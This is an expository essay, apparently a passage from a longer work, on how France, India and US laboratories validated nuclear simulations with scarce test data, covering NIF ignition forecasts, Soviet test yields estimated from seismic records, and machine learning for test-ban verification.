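In May 1995, while campaigning to succeed Mitterrand, Jacques Chirac said he had "yet to meet any competent member of the scientific community" who thought tests could already be simulated, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *France's Finger on Button To Resume Nuclear Testing*. In June, as president, he announced eight more tests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995), a panel of military experts had just advised him that scientists needed more data before they could rely on simulation, and that laboratory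 substitutes had to be ready by 2002.

Faure's report lists three kinds of test. One was a final test to approve a new warhead for submarine missiles, which the suspension had delayed. Others were tests of designs with larger margins. The rest were physics experiments with many instruments, meant to complete the reference data for calibrating and validating the simulations. Faure describes a programme in which scientists would repeatedly adjust their simulations to match experiments, until they no longer needed nuclear explosions for that purpose.

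Some people in France had suggested getting simulation techniques from the United States instead. Faure answered that the two countries used different weapons technologies and that France's deterrent had to be independent. His technical objection is consistent with the trouble American modelers had before 1992 in applying a calibration from one test to another. Even a large archive of foreign tests may therefore be a poor substitute for a country's own small archive.

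Chirac ended the series on 29 January 1996, after six of the eight tests. Faure had expected fewer than eight all along, but the tests had also caused protests around the world and what The Irish Times' *Relived Chirac says French N tests are over* called "bitter division" in the European Union, so the early end doesn't show that the scientists had obtained everything they wanted. Less than a month later, in a remark reprinted in CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026), Chirac said that France now had all it needed to take up the technological challenge of simulation. The simulation programme had barely begun, and the large laser it depended on was not due to fire its first shots until 2003.

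France signed the CTBT on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in 1998. Its Simulation programme, despite the name, combines computing with weapons physics and laboratory experiments, including work at the laser and at a radiography centre built under a treaty with Britain. In 1995 Faure, who supported the policy, asked how France would validate the warheads of its future forces without any tests. The CEA, which runs the programme, calls it a success and says that it ensures the weapons on French submarines and aircraft work. Because the evidence is secret, the public has only the government's assurance that France can validate warheads without tests.

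### India's 1998 tests

India tested one device in 1974, three on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Its statements about simulation grew stronger within a week. On 11 May the government said the tests were expected to carry its scientists "towards a sound computer simulation capability", according to the Press Information Bureau. Two days later it gave better simulation as a reason for the second round (Embassy of India, *India conducts nuclear tests*, 1998). On 17 May the atomic energy department and the defence research organisation announced that the tests had "significantly enhanced" India's ability to simulate new designs (DAE and DRDO, 1998).

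Scientists from the atomic energy department made a stronger claim about the data than any of these statements, according to Mainstream Weekly. They said that the tests were enough for a credible minimum deterrent and that the data were enough for India to move on to subcritical experiments. India declared its moratorium on that basis.

DAE and DRDO also said that the measured yields agreed with the design values. If so, the tests confirmed the designers' predictions, which is what validation requires. But some Western seismologists doubted the stated yield of the one thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, from the start. In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had represented the DRDO at the tests, publicly agreed with them. Varadarajan (2009) reported that he was the first member of the DRDO's team to do so. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), Santhanam said the yield had been far lower than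 claimed and concluded that India needed more thermonuclear tests and should not sign the CTBT.

The government rejected this. Its principal scientific adviser, R. Chidambaram, said that those who disputed the yield had to produce scientific evidence, and the national security adviser said that India needed no more tests. *India's NSA*, published by the Arms Control Association, noted that Santhanam had at first cited only unspecified seismic measurements and expert opinion. He later set out his reasons in an article.

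Santhanam's criticism of the simulation data is less direct, because it rests largely on the Indian strategic writer Bharat Karnad's account of a private conversation. Karnad had described in a book an unnamed defence official who urged the government to resume testing about six months after the 1998 tests and thought the hydrogen bomb test inadequate for developing simulation software. According to *Pokhran II not fully successful*, Karnad told The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper, in 2009 that the official was Santhanam, who had originally spoken to him on condition of anonymity.

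The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether India's data were sufficient, but the dispute shows that a doubtful measurement is hard to check when a country has few tests. Scientists with hundreds of results can compare the measurement with many others. India had one thermonuclear test and two conflicting accounts of how it went. Calibrating a model to a wrong measurement builds the error into the model, and India's moratorium ruled out repeating the test.

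### Whether simulation is a loophole

During the negotiations, India argued that the treaty would ban explosions but let advanced states keep improving their weapons by other means. Gujral wanted the treaty to end the "development and refinement" of nuclear weapons. After the General Assembly's vote, India's representative said that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had objected to the text because it allowed non-explosive testing (United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)). This was India's own account of its support, but Pakistan, which had no wish to help India, also complained in Geneva that the treaty would not ban all tests and could allow some improvement of weapons. Pakistan's ambassador nevertheless thought the treaty would do a lot to restrain new types of weapons.

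Holum replied that nobody could verify a ban on non-explosive experiments or "mathematical calculations". This is hard to dispute, especially for calculations, which leave no trace outside the computer. He also promised that stockpile stewardship would not enable the United States to build new types of nuclear weapons without testing. That was a prediction about how far simulation could go, and the Western nuclear powers would not commit to it in the treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States, Britain and France refused to name curbing weapon development as an aim of the treaty, but reluctantly let the preamble describe it as a consequence.

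Holum's promise looks weaker now that a nominee to run the American weapons programmes has credited stewardship with making a future stockpile possible without explosive tests. This is the kind of progress India expected, even if that stockpile contains no new types of weapon. The CEA points out that in 2016 the UN Security Council endorsed the simulation programmes as compatible with the treaty. But the five states with a veto in the Council run the largest programmes, so the endorsement is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares India's view.

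The other reply to India is that governments don't trust simulations without test data. Their conduct in the 1990s supports this. France put up with worldwide protests to get more data, and India said it wanted data too. China set off its last announced explosion on 29 July 1996, just before the negotiators met for their final session. But these governments had other motives. India wanted to prove that it had a working weapon, and Chirac had spoken of national prestige.

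If simulation needs test data to be trusted, the loophole most benefits the countries that tested most, so the reply doesn't refute India's complaint that the treaty is unequal. India's own position was not entirely consistent. In its statement of 11 May 1998, India called for a ban that would cover subcritical experiments, but also said it might carry some out.

### Would new American tests help other countries catch up?

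After President Trump's announcement in October 2025, some experts argued against testing because the American archive was already so large. Losey (2025) reported their view in *Experts*, an article for Defense News. They expected other countries to respond to full American tests with their own, which would give those countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. One more test would add about 0.1 percent to the American count, 2 percent to China's and a third to India's. These percentages only illustrate the argument, because a new test's value depends on what it measures. The difference in value might be even larger if the first reading outside the measured range matters more than many readings within it, as with the overloaded spring.

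Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended testing on other grounds. He called it a responsible way to "know what you have and make sure it operates properly". New tests could increase confidence in American weapons, as he argues, and still reduce America's lead over other countries, which is the experts' concern.

The experts' argument also assumes that other countries would test if the United States did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). American officials say China and Russia already test in secret, though nobody has independently confirmed this. If they do, the United States is giving up data that its rivals are collecting.

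## Laser fusion: a failed forecast and a successful one

Outsiders can check forecasts about laser fusion against what happened, which they can't do by comparing a warhead simulation with a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore in California aims 192 laser beams at a small target. X-rays from the heated target crush a capsule of hydrogen until some of the hydrogen fuses into helium. The laboratory's scientists wrongly expected the machine to achieve ignition soon after it opened in 2009. In late 2022, with a decade of NIF results to work from, they gave a new design about an even chance of ignition, and it ignited.

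Ignition means that fusion heats the fuel enough for the reaction to sustain itself briefly. In practice, scientists say a target has ignited when fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to it, the definition used in the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013). This leaves out the roughly 300 megajoules (MJ) that the machine draws from the power grid to fire a pulse of about 2 MJ, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. (One megajoule would run a 2-kilowatt kettle for about eight minutes.)

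### The forecast of 2009

In 2009 officials said that NIF would achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. George Miller, then the laboratory's director, expected it "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on", as quoted in Science News' *Ignition Failed*. Much of this confidence came from simulations based on well-tested theory and on experiments that included hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Many of these simulations predicted that NIF would ignite its target comfortably.

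The modelers therefore had good equations and plenty of data, but the data came from other conditions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Workshop on the Science of Fusion Ignition on NIF*, the record of a May 2012 meeting of more than 150 scientists, reports that researchers had tested the simulations extensively against experiments on smaller lasers. But they had generally not tested the models of the underlying physical processes over the range of conditions that NIF reached. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the ignition effort at the Department of Energy, told Science News that everyone knew the forecast was an extrapolation "beyond what we believed we could extrapolate to".

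Many simulations had predicted that Nova, an earlier Livermore laser built in 1984, would achieve ignition, but it never came close. In 1995 Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted that instabilities would prevent ignition at NIF. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) found that the simulation codes of the day could not calculate the whole process in three dimensions. Independent experts consulted for *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, thought ignition was unlikely at the first attempt, then planned for late 2010. These doubts proved more accurate than the simulations, at least about the timing.

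### What the failure revealed about the codes

The deadline passed without ignition, although the laser worked very well. *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Hinkel and colleagues, 2012) compared the experiments with two-dimensional simulations. The measured yields were usually five to ten times lower than the simulated ones.

Most of the other measurements agreed well with the simulations. Some of that agreement came from calibration, because in their detailed reconstructions the modelers adjusted the X-rays striking the capsule until the simulation reproduced its observed motion and timing. They also included the measured roughness of each capsule and every other effect they thought important. The simulated yields were still too high, and a few fully three-dimensional simulations did not fix this.

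Modelers had scaled the laser's power by ad hoc factors so that simulated capsules collapsed at the measured speed. The scientists at the May workshop also noticed that these factors didn't agree with measurements of the X-rays leaving the target. The factors were compensating for something missing or wrong in the models' physics, which is the problem with calibration that Li and Xiong described.

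*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) summarised the views of outside reviewers for the Department of Energy in July 2012. The best available codes had predicted that the designs then in use would ignite, or at least that fusion would heat their fuel substantially. Crandall wrote that the designs' failure to do either revealed "a significant lack of fidelity" in the simulations. The reviewers were most concerned that the codes were now of limited use in choosing the next experiments. The team had few shots available, so it badly needed a guide to which designs were worth trying.

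In December NNSA, which pays for the facility, told Congress that the mismatch reflected "an inadequate understanding of key physics issues", according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012). The agency also said that NIF had clearly met a key goal of discovering where codes and experiments disagreed. That description plays down the missed deadline, but the disagreement was useful information that nobody could have got from the simulations alone.

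Three years after the campaign ended, NNSA asked twenty experts for independent reviews, according to FPN's *DOE/NNSA Releases Two Important Reports and Status and Plans for Inertial Fusion* (2016). The resulting government report found that the codes that had predicted ignition were "not capturing the necessary physics to make such predictions with confidence", as quoted in *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The report blamed the campaign's failures on poor scientific management and a lack of appreciation for the codes' shortcomings.

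The 2016 review treated it as an open question whether NIF would ever reach ignition. Bodner said the review had confirmed his prediction, but that claim turned out to be premature. Crandall told AIP that the failed forecast had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from their archive of nuclear tests.

### Ten years of data

NIF fires only about ten full-scale fusion shots a year, so progress was slow. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) lists the main steps. In 2013 the NIF team showed that fusion was helping to heat the fuel. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 MJ, about 70 percent of the energy the laser delivered.

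The team then repeated the August design several times. None of the repeats achieved ignition, and the results showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and the laser pulse. But the modelers now had several measurements of the same design, so for the first time they could estimate how much its yield would vary from one shot to the next.

Meanwhile the designers used simulations to plan a target that would tolerate more imperfection, and engineers raised the laser's energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. The first shot at the higher energy, in September 2022, yielded more than 1 MJ but did not ignite. The designers then changed the target and the pulse for the December shot. According to FedScoop, they did this by traditional methods and used machine learning only to predict how the new design would perform.

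### Correcting a simulation with a few measurements

A toy car can illustrate the method. Suppose that it rolls down a frictionless ramp and then coasts along a level floor until friction stops it. (The numbers are invented.) If nothing else slows the car, then:

distance = ramp height ÷ friction coefficient

A modeler assumes a friction coefficient of 0.02. For a ramp 0.2 metres high, the equation predicts that the car will coast 10 metres, past a finish line at 8 metres. In all four runs, the car stops short of the line.

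| Run | Measured distance, 0.2 m ramp (m) | Friction worked out from the run | Predicted distance, 0.3 m ramp (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.040 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.050 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.030 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.035 | 8.6 |

Nobody measured the friction, but the equation gives its value for each run. The values varied, perhaps because of grit on the floor. The modeler then raises the ramp to 0.3 metres and uses the same four values. The car crosses the line in two of the four cases, so the forecast is a 50 percent chance of success. The original simulation would have predicted 15 metres and certain success. The four measured distances couldn't have produced a forecast for the higher ramp without the equation.

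Like the straight line fitted to the spring, this forecast would fail if something new happened beyond the measured range, such as the wheels wobbling at higher speed.

The Livermore team did much the same with far more variables. Spears and Peterson had already outlined, in *Deep learning for physics*, how to train a neural network on simulations and then improve it with experimental data. For ignition, Kustowski and colleagues first trained a surrogate model on about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design. They needed a surrogate because the statistical analysis takes about a million runs, far too many for the simulation itself.

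They used the surrogate to work out which imperfections would explain each shot's measurements. Like the friction in the toy example, these imperfections are hard to observe directly. They then combined the results from the August 2021 shot and its repeats, four shots in all, into a single description of how conditions vary.

To forecast the December shot, the team modified this description slightly to fit the new design, as Kruse, Kur and colleagues report in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*. They then ran a small set of new simulations and used them to adapt the old surrogate, which is much quicker than training a new one. With the adapted surrogate, they calculated the range of yields that the known imperfections would produce. The probability of ignition is the share of those yields above the laser's energy.

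The forecast needed both the measurements and the equations. A bell curve fitted to the old yields would have described the old design without predicting how the new one would perform. The forecast also included some human judgement. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took account of experts' prior expectations as well as experimental uncertainty.

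This forecast extrapolated much less from earlier experiments than the one in 2009. The laser's energy rose by 8 percent, and the new target was a modified version of one that NIF had used repeatedly. The forecast resembles the corrected model of a car's suspension in the National Research Council's example.

### 50 percent or 74 percent?

The shot on 5 December 2022 released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy and was the first to achieve ignition in a laboratory. Published accounts give different figures for how likely the team had thought ignition was.

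Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the fullest chronology. The team finished its analysis in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. It estimated the probability of ignition at just over 50 percent. The abstract of Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, a talk by a member of the team, dates a forecast of around 50 percent to a week before the shot. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told a press conference on 13 December that the forecast had been "better than 50%".

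The higher figure comes from a 2025 paper in *Science* by Brian Spears and others. Their model combined about 150,000 simulations with measured shots. It gave the December design a 74 percent chance of ignition and the preceding design about 0.5 percent. According to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, co-author Kelli Humbird said that later changes to the model's physics had raised its estimate from 50 to 70 percent. The 74 percent therefore appears to come from a version of the model that the team revised after learning the result.

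| Version of the model | December 2022 design | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the shot | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Science paper, 2025 | 74% | about 0.5% |

The 50.2 percent in the top row was the only forecast. The team had already fired the earlier design, and those shots supplied its data. By 2025 the ratio between the two designs had grown from about 3:1 to about 150:1, which makes ignition look much more predictable than it did in November 2022.

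The revised model may well be better, since Humbird's team had more time, more computing and more experiments to learn from. But modelers who know the result can easily favour changes that move a prediction towards it, even without meaning to, so the figure from before the shot is better evidence, although it is less impressive.

The laboratory disclosed the forecast only after the shot, so outsiders have to take its word for the date. The accounts agree, though, and anyone inventing a forecast after a success would probably have chosen a number higher than 50 percent.

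### What one success is worth

A single event can't show that a 50 percent forecast was badly wrong, because success and failure fit it equally well. The December result is useful mainly for comparing forecasts. After so many failures, a sceptic might reasonably have given the design a 5 percent chance. The Livermore model gave it ten times that, so the result favours the model over the sceptic by ten to one. It favours a forecast of 74 percent over one of 50 percent by only about one and a half to one.

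Even ten more full-scale shots, which take NIF about a year, might not show which of these two figures was closer to the truth. Ten shots would produce between three and seven ignitions about 90 percent of the time if the real chance of ignition is 50 percent, and about half the time if it is 74 percent.

The predicted yield was a harder test. The forecast gave a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ, so its median was about 2.05 MJ, and the actual yield was about one and a half times that. In 2012, the predictions had been five to ten times too high. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory account also gives a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or 2.7 to 4.1 MJ, which would be closer to the actual yield. That range is well above the median forecast, so it may describe the likely yield if the target ignited.

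Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and that the team hoped to repeat the exercise throughout 2023.

### Later shots

Kustowski and colleagues reported in November 2023 that further shots of the 2.05 MJ design had "validated the predictions". They plotted the results against the region where the model predicted half of all outcomes would fall. These results are better evidence than the December shot alone, but they come from the team that built the model, and the design was much like the one whose outcome the model had already predicted.

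They also presented forecasts for three designs that NIF had not yet tried. The chances of ignition ranged from about three in four to more than nine in ten. The yields were much less certain. For the baseline design, the model gave only an even chance that the yield would fall between 2.8 and 7.3 MJ.

*Igniting the future*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, lists seven more ignitions at NIF between July 2023 and April 2025, with yields from 2.4 to 8.6 MJ. These yields look broadly compatible with the forecasts, but a list of successes can't show how often a design failed to ignite. Several of the shots also used 2.2 MJ of laser energy, while the three forecasts assumed 2.05 MJ. A proper test would compare each forecast, dated before its shot, with the result, and include shots that failed to ignite.

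The record shot shows why such forecasts are so broad. On 7 April 2025 the team retested a design that had earlier produced 5 MJ, and this time it produced 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse. A model can estimate how often a shot will go this well, but it can't predict a particular shot closely without knowing the quality of its target and pulse. More laser energy helps because it makes the results less variable, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NIF Experiments and Record-Breaking Results* (2025).

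NIF conducts hundreds of experiments a year but designs only a fraction of them for ignition. Accurate simulations reduce the number of experiments needed, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025). This reduction depends on having fired similar targets before.

Kustowski and colleagues suggest that their predictions could also inform decisions about upgrading the laser. Their simulations indicate that performance might level off after an upgrade. That forecast would again extend beyond the measurements, although from a much better starting point than in 2009. The model learned its imperfections from shots that yielded 1.35 MJ or less, so using it for an upgrade would mean assuming that they have similar effects at much higher yields. *Learning interpretable ICF hot spot models with deep learning* notes that the simple models scientists use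 to infer conditions inside the fuel may become less accurate as fusion releases more energy. Even the measurements would then be harder to interpret.

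## Estimating secret nuclear tests from seismic records

The Livermore team inferred imperfections that nobody had observed directly from a handful of fusion shots. American seismologists had a similar task in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. Stations around the world recorded the explosions clearly, but the Soviet government kept the yields secret.

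The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (kt), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they had kept to the limit since 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. To check the Soviet claim, seismologists needed a formula for estimating yield from the size of a tremor, and they had to calibrate it on explosions elsewhere.

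### From ground motion to kilotons

P waves are the first waves to reach a distant station after an underground explosion. They squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass, as sound does with air. Seismologists measure how strongly the ground moves, correct for distance and take a logarithm. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. One extra unit of magnitude means the ground moved ten times as much.

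Magnitude and yield are related by a simple formula:

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield)

The yield is in kilotons, and a and b are numbers that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) used American tests in Nevada whose yields the government had published. Its result for large explosions, rearranged into this form, has a = 3.96 and b = 0.8. A tenfold increase in yield therefore adds 0.8 to the magnitude, and a 150 kt test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

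The government kept its own values of a and b secret. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the original American relation came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

### Why Soviet tests looked larger

Nevada is geologically active, and the hot upper mantle beneath it absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, cooler rock that absorbs less. An explosion there therefore produced a stronger signal at distant stations than one of the same yield in Nevada. Anyone who estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the strength of Nevada signals would overestimate it.

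The French site in the Sahara also sits on hot rock. Although the two calibration sites were on different continents, they shared one kind of geology, so agreement between them could not have revealed the problem. The spring's five readings below 120 newtons had the same weakness.

An American test in 1965 had shown that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. The government announced a yield of 80 kt for the explosion, on an Alaskan island, but the formula gave 300 kt based on its seismic magnitude, 3.75 times the announced yield.

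The size of the error follows from the formula. If a site adds an amount d to the magnitude, an analyst who ignores this will solve:

a + b × log10(estimated yield) = a + b × log10(true yield) + d

The a on each side cancels, which leaves:

estimated yield = true yield × 10^(d/b)

Evernden and Marsh put d at 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. With b = 0.8, that makes the estimate too high by a factor of 10^0.5625, or about 3.7. The Alaskan error corresponds to nearly the same d, 0.46.

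The largest Soviet tests of the early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2. The yield an analyst estimates from that magnitude depends heavily on the correction. The last column below shows the yield an analyst would estimate for a test of exactly 150 kt using each of the other corrections, assuming 0.45 is right.

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 (kt) | Estimated yield of a true 150 kt test (kt) |
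|---|---|---|
| 0 | 631 | 548 |
| 0.20 (US government, from 1977) | 355 | 308 |
| 0.35 (lowest specific estimate in Evernden and Marsh) | 230 | 200 |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 173 | 150 |

More seismic stations would not have settled the disagreement over the correction, because averaging over many stations had already reduced the random error in the magnitudes of the five largest explosions to about 0.018. The official correction and Evernden and Marsh's differed by 0.25, about fourteen times as much.

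### Measuring the correction without Soviet yields

Seismologists could have found the correction d most simply from the yields of a few Soviet tests. Under the treaty, each side was to hand over the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct testing area after ratification. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988, so for twelve years seismologists had to find d by other means.

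One method used Rayleigh waves instead of P waves. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface, and the long ones that seismologists use for this purpose lose little strength over hot mantle. Evernden and Marsh took a formula linking these waves to yield, based on explosions in hard rock at many sites around the world, and applied it to 33 Soviet tests whose magnitudes Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had carefully measured. The yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times those from Rayleigh waves. Subtracting 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. For Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, subtracting 0.35 was enough.

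Hot rock also slows P waves down, so their travel times indicate how much strength they lose. Soviet bulletins had published the times when P waves reached a station at Semipalatinsk for decades. Evernden had calculated a correction of 0.45 ± 0.02 from these records, without using the yield of any Soviet test. A third method, based on which frequencies the rock had filtered out, reportedly gave 0.35 ± 0.1.

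Some seismologists had worried that the Rayleigh waves were distorted, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which adds waves like those of a small earthquake. Evernden and Marsh replied that most experts no longer saw any evidence of this distortion at Semipalatinsk. The travel times answer this objection better, since they don't depend on Rayleigh waves.

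Evernden and Marsh also compared the entire US and Soviet testing programmes. They argued that if the two countries' weapons were broadly similar, the spread of yields should be too. The spreads were similar when the correction suggested by seismology was used. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that Soviet weapons resembled American ones, which outsiders couldn't check.

Even with the full correction, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978 had estimated yields of about 155 to 195 kt, averaging 175, which was above the 150 kt limit. Evernden and Marsh said this did not necessarily mean cheating, and the uncertainty in the correction supports their view. Increasing the correction by 0.05 would lower 175 kt to 150, and the methods for finding the correction disagreed by 0.10. Van der Vink and Paine add that all the tests fell within the scatter expected, at 90 percent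 confidence, from explosions of 150 kt or less. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

The public seismic records were good enough to make violations of 300 kt or more very doubtful, but not to distinguish a test of 150 kt from one of 175 kt.

### The accusations against Moscow

The Air Force runs the American network that monitors nuclear tests. When the 150 kt limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates should be corrected, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

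The panel wanted to be fairly sure that its correction was not too large, because that can make an illegal test look legal. But a correction that is too small makes legal tests look illegal. By Evernden and Marsh's figures, a Soviet test would have had to stay below about 73 kt, half the legal limit, to pass under the official correction. A government can reasonably prefer false alarms to missed violations if it treats an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but calling the result a likely violation is much harder to justify.

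Evernden and Marsh thought the choice was political. They wrote that the government had set the value of 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat", although evidence presented at the time pointed to at least 0.40. The Defense Department's own researchers had found the effect in the early 1970s, and the department had cleared their work for publication.

van der Vink and Paine went further. They argued that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismology in order to delay one. Their clearest example concerns what officials called a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, which means that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150 kt test would fall between 75 and 300 kt. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kt might therefore "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. In fact a 300 kt test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or lower, and an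 equal chance of measuring 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not have counted on the error working in its favour.

The factor of 2 also understated what seismologists could do, because it assumed that they used P waves alone. If they combine Z kinds of wave, each uncertain by a factor K, the combined uncertainty is:

combined factor = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two yield estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. This works only if their errors are independent. If all the estimates use the same wrong site correction, combining them doesn't remove that error.

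Neither van der Vink nor Paine was a neutral observer. Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was funding scientists to collect seismic data near Semipalatinsk. Gregory van der Vink had directed a study for Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well as the on-site method the Reagan administration preferred. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it, and the committee's chairman published a rebuke with the hearing transcript. A former Pentagon official said that some of his colleagues hoped the on-site method would slow progress towards a test ban. This is fairly strong evidence of political motives in the later dispute,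 but weaker evidence of them in the 1977 scientific panel.

By February 1990, the government no longer alleged likely violations in its annual report to Congress. It said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The on-site method was called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and analysts estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The estimate also depended on a formula fitted to earlier American tests and on knowledge of the rock, although officials described the method as a direct measurement. For one American test in granite, with a known yield of 62 kt, the cable data gave an average of 110 kt. Analysts got 60 kt only when they used the portion of the record recommended on the basis of past experience.

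In 1988 the two governments compared the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Scientists from both countries attended each test. A seismic estimate of 113 kt for the Soviet test came close to the on-site measurement. The US government refused to release the official yield even though Moscow had given permission, according to van der Vink and Paine, so outsiders could not fully check the match.

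CORRTEX measurements put the yield of the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kt, which was over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140 kt. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, but the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had registered an American violation. The results differ by no more than 16 percent, well within the accuracy that either side claimed. The experiment therefore supports the view that the two methods were comparable, but two explosions are too few to show which was better.

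A little more evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had measured another kind of seismic wave from four of the more recent tests. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within about 30 percent, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

### Machine learning with very few explosions

The CTBT's monitoring network has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337, so seismologists are now much better at recording explosions. But the Arms Control Association counts only ten nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, six of them North Korean. That is far too few to train a machine-learning model that needs thousands of examples.

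Researchers can avoid the shortage of nuclear test data by choosing a task with plenty of examples, such as identifying false events. The network's software automatically groups signals from different stations into possible events, often wrongly. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, report that human analysts rejected more than 58 percent of the automatic events in their data. Each rejection is a training example that doesn't require a nuclear test.

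The method copies part of the analysts' reasoning. A physical model predicts which stations should have recorded an event of a given size and place, and what they should have recorded. The program then scores how well the data fit these predictions. The absence of a signal also counts as evidence, because if a nearby, sensitive station recorded nothing, the event probably never happened. In simulated trials, this approach could beat standard machine-learning methods, particularly when there were few training examples, because the physical model supplied some of the information that would otherwise have to be learned from data.

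The program is trained to match the analysts' judgments, so it would also reproduce any mistakes they regularly make. It distinguishes real events from false ones, but not whether a real event was an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear test.

To study nuclear explosions themselves, researchers often have to simulate the data. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for tests too small for the seismic network to identify. They considered what inspectors might learn on site by measuring gamma rays from the debris a month to a year after the test. The yield affects these measurements, but so do several things that inspectors might not know, including how long ago the test took place.

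The team simulated 66 million measurements over a wide range of yields and conditions. They trained models to decide whether a yield was above or below a chosen threshold, and to estimate the yield itself. With a threshold of 1 kilogram of TNT, the best model was right more than 95 percent of the time for yields within 100 grams of the threshold. For yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms, the estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average, and about four-fifths were between 16.5 percent too low and 19.7 percent too high.

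The 66 million measurements include ten versions of each simulated case, each with different random noise. The researchers kept all ten together in either the training data or the test data, so the models could not score well just by matching test cases to near-copies in the training data, as the neural network that crashed its simulation had done.

But every measurement in the study came from a simulation. If the simulation leaves out something that affects a real detector, both the training data and the test data will leave it out too, so the omission will not lower the score. The study is therefore evidence only that the yield can be recovered if the simulation is right, and it does not validate the method on real measurements. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues do not expect data from real tests to become readily available. They suggest that if even a few measurements did become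 available, they could be used to adapt the models, much as the Livermore team adapted its surrogate to real fusion shots.

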